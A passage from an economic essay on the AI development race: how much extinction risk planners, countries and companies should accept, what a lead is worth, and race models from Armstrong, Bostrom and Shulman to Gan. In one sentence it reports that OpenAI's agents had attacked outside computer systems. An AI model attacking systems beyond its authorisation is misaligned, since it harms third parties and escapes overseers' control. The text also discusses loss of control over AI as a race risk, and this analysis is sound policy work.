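With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life is *ū* + log *c*. For this value to rise from 6 to 10, log *c* must rise by 4, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent.

| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of AI use | Risk of extinction accepted |
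|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The accepted risk falls so far because extra wealth soon stops adding much to life. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. Jones's limit for that case is half as high, about 7 per cent, because ordinary growth would bring part of that gain without the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more detailed model. Once γ exceeds 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

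The results are also sensitive to the yearly risk, which Jones made up for illustration. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, and the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

Rich and poor people should disagree about the gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to go on for about 11 years and accept a risk of about 11 per cent, while someone who consumes twice the average would not start. Many people in poor countries might therefore favour a faster pace than Americans, if they expected to share in the gains.

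Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble at adoption. With γ at 2 and growth at 10 per cent, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If AI also halved the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the limit would rise to 29 per cent. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and a lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe.

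Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds on this point. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. His analysis is person-affecting, meaning that it counts only people who already exist. Suppose someone with 40 years left could expect 1,400 if AI succeeded. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, so launching raises that person's life expectancy, and is justified in Bostrom's simplest model, even at a 97 per cent risk of death. He warns that this model compares only life expectancies. His later models allow for extra years being worth less and for safety improving with time, but he still concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

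Whether people alive today gain from delay depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. About 1 per cent of people die each year in Jones's model. If successful AI would prevent nearly all those deaths, a year's delay adds roughly one percentage point to each living person's chance of dying before it arrives. Delay is then worth it to them if each year lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point or more. On the AI Futures Project's numbers, the first year would lower it by 35 points, so even someone who cared only about people alive today should want to wait. That person should want to hurry only if safety research would achieve almost nothing.

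Bostrom often favours moving quickly at first and pausing late, just before full deployment, when researchers can study the system they are worried about. Gan's model gives this some support. In the basic scenario, the best time to start a year's pause is the very beginning. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early is useless for later models, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then cuts the risk by 48 points instead of 45, a modest gain.

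The main objection to Bostrom's analysis is that it leaves out future people. If they counted for ten times as much in total as those alive today, a risk reduction of about 0.1 percentage points, instead of 1, would justify a year's delay. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in his introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk but left this out for length. A critic pointed out in a discussion of the paper that living people also want their children to survive and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, and studies it as one part of a more complicated view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nonetheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

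A planner acting for the whole world should slow down if they give weight to future people or expect safety research to be productive. They may prefer to go fast if they count only people alive today and expect little from safety research. Either way, the planner gains nothing from one company or country finishing before another.

### A country

A government usually puts its own citizens first, so leave out foreigners and future generations. Governments already put a price on small risks to life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. American agencies use values of $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). With about 340 million people and $13 million per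 life, one percentage point of extinction risk costs Americans

340 million × $13 million × 0.01 ≈ $44 trillion

At $10 million per life, the figure is $34 trillion. Either sum exceeds gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, which is about $29 trillion, or $85,000 per person. People could not pay it at once, but it is the value of the rest of their lives, about 40 years for an average adult.

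Suppose that slowing AI down cost the United States 5 per cent of GDP for ten years, or about $14.5 trillion. Americans would still be better off if the slowdown reduced the risk by a third of a percentage point. They would need a larger reduction if the delay also postponed cures, for the reason Bostrom gives.

The case for spending on safety is similar. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They object that appealing to the whole long-term future would justify sacrifices more extreme than a democratic government can impose on the present generation. They propose that governments fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, and also spend what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

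Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, as people limited their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, counting only the people alive today.

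That answer is hard to reconcile with the assumptions. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth $25,000 to each person but would cost each person $85,000. The model seems to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which would make safety look ten times cheaper than it is. The published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. A simpler test avoids the problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points. It is an open question whether any programme could do that, but it requires much less than removing the risk altogether.

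### Why a large country might race anyway

These calculations exclude any benefit to foreigners, yet they still give the American government a strong reason for caution. Like the mill owner behind the river bank, the government would gain enough to pay for some safety on its own, though it may still pay for too little. But free-riding cannot explain why a country would reject a measure whose benefits to its own citizens were several times its cost.

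One possible explanation is that governments do not believe in the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei observes that AI's opportunities, not its risks, now drive many political decisions. He partly blames the sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024 for the backlash. But disbelief would justify ignoring the danger only if it were nearly complete. If a government gives a one-in-ten chance that the researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent is right, and otherwise expects no danger, it should still put the risk at 0.5 per cent, which costs Americans $22 trillion.

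Such doubt may weaken as the danger becomes easier to see. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that people now have to extrapolate to understand why advanced AI could be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they will only need to look at what existing systems do. He therefore thinks an agreement between the United States and China is more plausible than most people assume. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Security incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training, but the White House accord that followed contained no reported limit on pace.

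Short political horizons are another candidate. If a risk of one percentage point is spread evenly over ten years, a president with two years left in office faces a fifth of it, which still costs Americans nearly $9 trillion. A short term in office therefore weakens the incentive to slow down but does not remove it. The larger difficulty is that voters would notice a lost lead but not an averted catastrophe. Dasdan argues that even cautious leaders speed up because they see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as a possible, distant one. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that people find their own mortality tangible and extinction speculative. Taking extinction seriously may even make them less patient, because someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save.

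Covid-19 is a rough test of these two explanations. Politicians had the same terms of office during the pandemic as they have now, yet the country bore very large costs to avoid deaths. This suggests visibility matters more than the electoral calendar. The comparison is limited because people could protect themselves from the virus by staying at home, which nobody can do with AI.

A government may also believe in the danger but doubt that its own restraint would reduce it. If a rival will build the same system a year later with the same care, slowing down alone gives Americans only one more year before they face the same step. The $44 trillion is the value of removing a percentage point of risk, and a unilateral pause might remove very little. President Trump gave a reason of this kind for rejecting a slowdown, saying that China would catch up. His worry that others would use the time to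 get ahead differs from free-riding, in which a country hopes others will do the work. Public statements can hide other motives, but of the explanations here, this one best fits what the American government has said.

### A company

A company has far less to lose than a country. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, counts only its own value, and would lose all of it in a catastrophe. Each percentage point of risk then costs it $10 billion in expectation. The table compares this with the two larger calculations. The calculation for the world uses an average of $3 million per life, because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety.

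| Who decides | What the decider counts | Expected loss from one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 8 billion lives at $3 million each | $240 trillion |
| The United States | 340 million lives at $13 million each | $44 trillion |
| A company | Its own value of $1 trillion | $10 billion |

The company's loss is about 1/4,400 of the country's. The company would accept an extra percentage point of risk for anything that raised its value by more than 1 per cent, and a successful product launch can do that in a day. A start-up worth $10 billion would need a gain of only $100 million to accept the same risk. If it expects to fail unless it catches up with the leaders, it has even less to lose, because its owners would be left with nothing whether it failed cautiously or recklessly.

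Limited liability widens the gap for disasters that leave a working legal system behind. Shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but its creditors and victims cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. Suppose a $1 trillion company can add $30 billion to its value by skipping some tests, and this creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would run the tests. But the company can pay out only what it owns, and the victims bear the rest. Its expected loss is therefore about $10 billion, and skipping the tests leaves it about $20 billion better off on average.

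After an extinction there would be no courts and nobody to sue, so limited liability makes no difference. The company ignores most of the harm because its accounts do not include other people's lives. Insurance would not help either, since no insurer would be left to pay a claim.

Some of a company's owners have more to lose than the company does. Take a pension fund with $100 billion, of which $10 billion is a 1 per cent stake in an AI company. If the company adds a percentage point of catastrophic risk to raise its value by $20 billion, the fund's stake gains $200 million. But a catastrophe would destroy all of the fund's holdings, so its expected loss from the added risk is $1 billion. The fund should vote against the plan on financial grounds alone. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company has no such reason to object.

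The founder, like the herder who feared the disease, has a life to lose. Suppose he owns $10 billion of the company's shares. A plan that raises the company's value by 1 per cent makes him $100 million richer, but someone that wealthy would probably not accept a 1 per cent chance of death for that. Jones's utility function supports this, because the value of a life rises faster than wealth when γ is above 1. The same applies to well-paid employees. A company run by people who believed in the danger might therefore be much more careful than the $10 billion figure implies.

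This personal caution has limits, because the founder would also enjoy the cures and longer life that Bostrom describes, and he may give no weight to future people. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. It also concludes that shared safety methods may not always reduce the total risk, since a method that makes a system somewhat safer could lead such people to launch it when they would otherwise have waited.

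The founder's caution also depends on what he expects his rivals to do. If he thinks only he could build the dangerous system, waiting protects his life. But if he thinks a competitor will build it a month later with no more care than he would take, waiting gives him one more month of safety, and he loses whatever he would have gained from the lead.

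## What a developer or a country gains by being ahead

A founder who lets a competitor launch first could earn income later and lose some customers to the competitor. If the technology has military uses, his country might lose power to another. He may also believe that the competitor is more reckless or would put the technology to worse uses. These are all private returns to speed, but they differ in their value to everyone else. Some of what a developer gains by hurrying is new wealth, some is a transfer from another developer, and the rest is only protection from losses that a rival's hurry would cause.

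### Earlier income

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. It reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The company listed its shares on 19 November in the largest stock-market debut on record. OpenAI may list next year, but its revenue has not grown since September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

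| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (at listing) | $1.25 trillion (latest financing) |
| Commitments to buy computing power | nearly $900 billion | about $750 billion |

Suppose a one-month delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by a month. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the delay would reduce the company's value by about 0.8 per cent, or $12.5 billion. Anthropic would also still have to pay for computing power. Its commitments come to $7.5 billion a month if spread evenly over ten years, so the delay might cost $20 billion in all, or 1.3 per cent of the company's value. In Gan's main scenario, a month's pause at the start raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 to about 28 per cent. A company that believed those numbers would pause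 even if it cared only about its own value. Earlier income is therefore a weak reason to race for anyone who thinks the danger is large and that safety research works, but it is a sufficient reason for a company that expects a month's pause to lower the risk by less than a percentage point.

Most of this return is also a gain to society. Customers buy a model because it is worth at least its price to them, and competition leaves them much of the benefit. According to Morningstar data cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024. In Bostrom's analysis, patients who would live to see medical progress if it came earlier also gain. Any harm the product does to people who never bought it reduces the gain to society.

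### Sales taken from rivals

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Many large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A developer that falls behind can therefore lose existing sales.

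Both companies saw this in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on many tests when it came out in September, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Astra soon accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, against 8 per cent for Claude Fable. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145 per cent to about 45 per cent. Then OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received and OpenAI's sales stalled. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and is now trying to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* in The Business Times. Investors' wider doubts about AI probably explain part of that drop.

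When customers switch developers, most of one developer's gain is another's loss. Imagine that releasing a better model a month early moves $5 billion of profit from a rival to the developer and leaves the customers who switch $1 billion better off. The early release is worth $1 billion to society as a whole, but the developer would spend up to $5 billion on it, or skip testing worth that much. If the rival hurries just as much, neither wins customers from the other, and both have still spent the money or skipped the testing.

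Some of this return comes from avoiding losses, especially for a company with large fixed payments. If a company has $80 billion in annual sales and $70 billion in fixed annual payments, losing a quarter of its sales turns a $10 billion profit into a $10 billion loss. The commitments a company makes to stay ahead therefore make falling behind more dangerous.

### How long leads last and what they are worth

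Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161 points, two more than OpenAI's best model, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 169, and Anthropic regained it on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Eight days later, Epoch AI (November 2026) found OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

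The best score rose by 13 points between June and November, so a five-point lead equalled about two months of progress. That lead lasted little more than a week because OpenAI had a successor nearly ready. Epoch estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months.

If the benefit of being ahead is extra sales during the lead, a shorter lead is worth less. If being ahead brings $2 billion a month in profit, a four-month lead is worth $8 billion and an eight-day lead about half a billion. But short leads also make speed more tempting, because a developer that is a week behind can take the lead by saving two weeks, while one that is two years behind can't and one that is two years ahead doesn't need to. Developers in a close race can therefore act recklessly even when the winner gains little. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly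 argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that front-runners have less reason to trade safety for speed as their lead grows.

Investors may have a much larger prize in mind. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic before the listing, expects that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". That could mean one winner or several companies that stay close together, and the valuations fit either reading. With Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, investors could be expecting the two firms to share a market. They could also be expecting a single winner worth $2.75 trillion, and giving Anthropic about a 55 per cent chance of being that winner.

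The record of short leads also comes from a period when people did most of the research. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a small lead might grow instead of closing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's plans as depending on reaching that stage, and notes that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Askell and colleagues distinguish a race with an end point from a perpetual one, in which companies keep spending to stay ahead and nobody finally wins. The 2026 figures look like those of a perpetual race, so the case for a decisive prize depends on expecting that to change.

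### Whether the first country to superintelligence would dominate

A military and political lead mostly transfers power from one country to another, because the country that is behind becomes easier to coerce. For a country that fears being coerced, being ahead also prevents a loss. The stakes depend on how large an advantage AI could give. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival depends on staying ahead of China.

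Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before they attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field. The case has four steps:

1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely.
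3. Every other country's security and prosperity then depend on who holds that advantage.
4. At least one rival is racing to get it, or will.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Large numbers of AGI systems could do most of the work in an economy and speed up research, and the country that owned them could use its wealth and technology to build weapons. A government that saw even a one-in-ten chance of permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship would have reason to go to great lengths to prevent it.

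Aschenbrenner also cites the danger of catastrophe as a reason to race, because a country with a "healthy lead" can use part of it for safety when the most dangerous stage arrives. A country a year ahead, unlike one only a week ahead, could take the 12-month pause in Gan's scenario without being overtaken.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the advantage may never come. Very advanced AI might defeat an opponent whose systems are far behind, but not one whose systems are a step or two behind. Followers can stay close by training their models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. Theft is possible because AI companies' security is at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only level 5 stops a determined, well-funded state. A country that expected to fall behind permanently might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. And military strength still depends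 on large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the leader tried to escape these problems by letting AI improve itself too fast for anyone to react, people would be more likely to lose control of the system. A government that cannot control its own AI cannot use it to dominate others. They admit that none of their points is conclusive. For instance, security could improve, and rivals might not dare to attack.

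Their doubts weaken the fear of being dominated as well as the hope of dominating. If a year's lead would not let America dominate China, it would probably not let China dominate America either, and coming second would be bad but not final. America's lead in released models may be close to the four months that Epoch AI estimates, since the strongest open models include Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi. Four months would cover a third of the year-long pause. American companies may have better models that they have not released, but Chinese companies may too.

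### The dangers a race adds

Even large gains from being ahead may not justify the risks of racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races could lose, set off a war, or lose control of AI along with everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to war. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody can reliably count or compare AI capabilities, so two governments could both expect to win a confrontation. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide, and a weaker state might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A country might also strike first to stop a rival from pulling ahead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a first strike would happen, because America and China both have nuclear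 weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. But they point out that America risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a rival's AI that was visibly improving itself could look like a greater threat.

The plan to build a healthy lead and then use it for safety depends on avoiding such a war. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China to hold back while America extends its lead, and then to accept terms that America dictates. It also requires an American government that wants to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

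Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a model dangerous helps only if the developer is in a position to stop. Technical research doesn't remove every danger either, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help a small group seize power or give a rival a reason to attack. Agreements and laws that might prevent these outcomes take time, and faster computers do little to speed up negotiations.

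They express the argument as payoffs to one country, in which only the order matters:

| Outcome | The case for racing | After adding the dangers | After also doubting the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| This country alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Against a rival that holds back, racing and holding back now both yield 3, but against a rival that races, racing still yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A country with these payoffs could never do worse by racing, and it would do better if there were any chance that its rival raced.

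Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends on mutual restraint being better than racing alone, and they argue that cooperation has further benefits. If these raised the payoff for mutual restraint to 4, the game would become a stag hunt, and holding back would be the better choice for a country that thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. The dispute would then be about whether countries can trust each other to hold back. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless of what it did.

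Rendall and colleagues think such certainty about China is unjustified. They say China's public statements and behaviour do not suggest a race to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. America has even let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This evidence is limited, because a government with a secret programme wouldn't announce it. But if China is not yet racing, an American effort to get there first could give it a reason to start.

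### The belief that one's own victory is safer

A company that cares about the whole world still has a reason to race if it thinks its rivals are worse. Suppose a developer believes that its own victory would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's 10 per cent. If hurrying raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, then by its own estimate the total risk falls by 0.5 points. Even if the hurry itself adds 0.3 points of risk, speeding up still seems to make the world safer. But if the rival believes the same about the developer and hurries too, each has the same chance of winning as before, and the total risk is 0.6 points higher.

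Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a similar argument when the company gave up an earlier safety commitment. According to the newsletter Memorandum, he told TIME that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, the leader would change but the world would be no safer. In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Its six-week delay in November shows that a company can hold this view and still pause briefly on its own.

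If a developer is right that it is safer than its rivals, its winning would prevent a loss for everyone, and society should want it to win. But two rivals cannot each be safer than the other, so when both hurry for this reason, at least one is mistaken. The belief is also convenient, because it gives a company a public-spirited reason to do what would make it richer. Governments can make the same mistake. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would entrench a foreign dictatorship, and Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

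### What a developer gains by being careful

Developers can also benefit from being cautious. Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI in 2019, note that customers may pay more for safe products and avoid companies with a bad reputation, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can punish carelessness. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they generally don't abandon testing. Askell and colleagues suggest the most plausible reason is that these pressures make them bear more of the cost of failure.

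Askell and colleagues expected the pressures to make products safe to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and often neither can its developer or a regulator. Many of the people harmed would not be customers. Laws may come too slowly, and companies can move to countries with looser ones. A follower can also learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. They accepted that these advantages might outweigh the gains from being early.

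Events since then support their doubts about customers, because the visible swings in OpenAI's revenue followed the quality of its models. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, even though its agents had attacked outside computer systems only months before. Sales stalled when customers found the next model disappointing. OpenAI may still have lost some business over the attacks that doesn't show in the totals, and the attacks involved research systems more than the products people were buying.

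Pressure from courts and regulators is harder to see in the figures. Business Today counted about 80 pages on risks in Anthropic's prospectus and 48 on the business. Such warnings help protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, but they do not compensate other people its models harm. The White House accord adds no penalty for carelessness because it is voluntary.

Where these incentives fall short, companies may still cooperate. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make this more likely:

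- developers trust one another;
- they gain a lot if all of them cooperate;
- a developer that cooperates alone loses little;
- a developer that exploits the others' cooperation gains little;
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust and the sense of a shared danger have both grown. In September Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic has committed to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

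The conditions about gains and losses look less favourable. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, and lost sales are expensive for it because its payments are fixed. A company that exploits a rival's pause may lead only briefly, but customers who pay by use can switch to it immediately. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, and after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI postponed its share listing. ABC News connects the delay with OpenAI's safety work, but Yeni Şafak reports that the company wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first.

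A pause is also more likely to lose a company its lead when the race is close. A company two months ahead can pause for six weeks and stay in front, but a company eight days ahead would probably fall behind its rival.

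## How a prize for arriving first changes speed and safety

A developer that is eight days behind can catch up by cutting eight days from its testing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this temptation, with several teams competing to create the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. They showed how a prize for finishing first can make every team less careful. Economists have since added limited resources and calendar time to such models and estimated how large the effect could be.

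### Teams that trade safety for a better chance of winning

In the model, each team has a random capability, *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams never finish their AIs, so their precautions do not change these probabilities.

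In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. They call *e* enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company can have low enmity without goodwill toward its rivals. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because arriving first brings only a modest advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy. Enmity therefore measures the prize for arriving first, which is the part of the benefit that a team loses if a rival gets there before it.

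The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes who wins if μ is 10. If μ is 0.5, even the least skilled team can overtake a careful leader by dropping a little over half of its precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because who wins matters only if the AI works. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

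*s* = μ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. Real teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting a few precautions in answer to the others' cuts. With μ at 1, the risk is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity of 0.5** | 0% | 60% |
| **Enmity of 1** | 50% | 80% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes winning worth more. Adding teams also raises it, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Each team wins half the time when there are two teams, but only a fifth of the time when there are five. Its precautions therefore benefit it less in the larger race, while cutting them improves its chances of winning by just as much. Cutting corners gains a team less when skill matters more, so with five teams and an enmity of 1, doubling μ lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent.

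The teams gain nothing when they all cut back on safety. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each wins half the time and the AI works half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had to maintain complete safety, each would still win half the time, but the AI would always work, so the expected payoff would be 0.5.

Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then take full precautions, and only weak ones take fewer. A weak team wins only when every team is weak, which is less likely among five teams than among two. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. With μ at 1, however, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent.

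A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since the only drawback of precautions is losing points in the race. All of the risk in the model therefore comes from the race by assumption, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much of the real risk comes from racing. The teams also choose only once, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that in such a static race no team can watch a rival and respond.

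### Racing towards something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely if that company gets there first. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

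In the model, a company that reaches AGI can expect to gain if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies spend so little on safety that reaching AGI has negative expected value even for the winner, but they still race. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

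Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it if all goes well, and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every company 50. If the chance of catastrophe is 70 per cent, the winner expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50, or −5, so each company would rather that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, a company that stays out expects −35. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −20, the average of −5 and −35. It would still join if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 70 per cent to anything below 85.

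A herder adds a cow because he gains from it, but above the critical number, each company takes part in a project that it would pay to prevent. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the same article that this may be why some companies support regulation, because a limit on everyone would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe while investing billions in the race. This fits his explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that they expect to gain from AGI and think the risk is tolerable. In the example above, a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent expects a gain of 85 from winning.

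Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above the critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they can put more into both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources increase the risk when the number of companies is above the critical number.

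### The value of a month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster a prize makes developers go. It adds rivals to the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan calls this stretch of development the takeoff period. Three developers go through it, each with its own models and computing power. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, which is 50 per cent at full speed. Safety research gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest.

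In the model, a developer that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 per cent, arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is smaller than one might expect because computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do, and doubling the pace of research takes four times as much computing power.

As with a pause, slower research leaves more time to learn about safety but prolongs the exposure to the models in use. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in total hazard for each extra month that slower research adds:

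*V* = *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*)

Here *x* is the research share, *H*′(*x*) is the hazard added by a small increase in research, and τ(*x*) is the time that increase saves.

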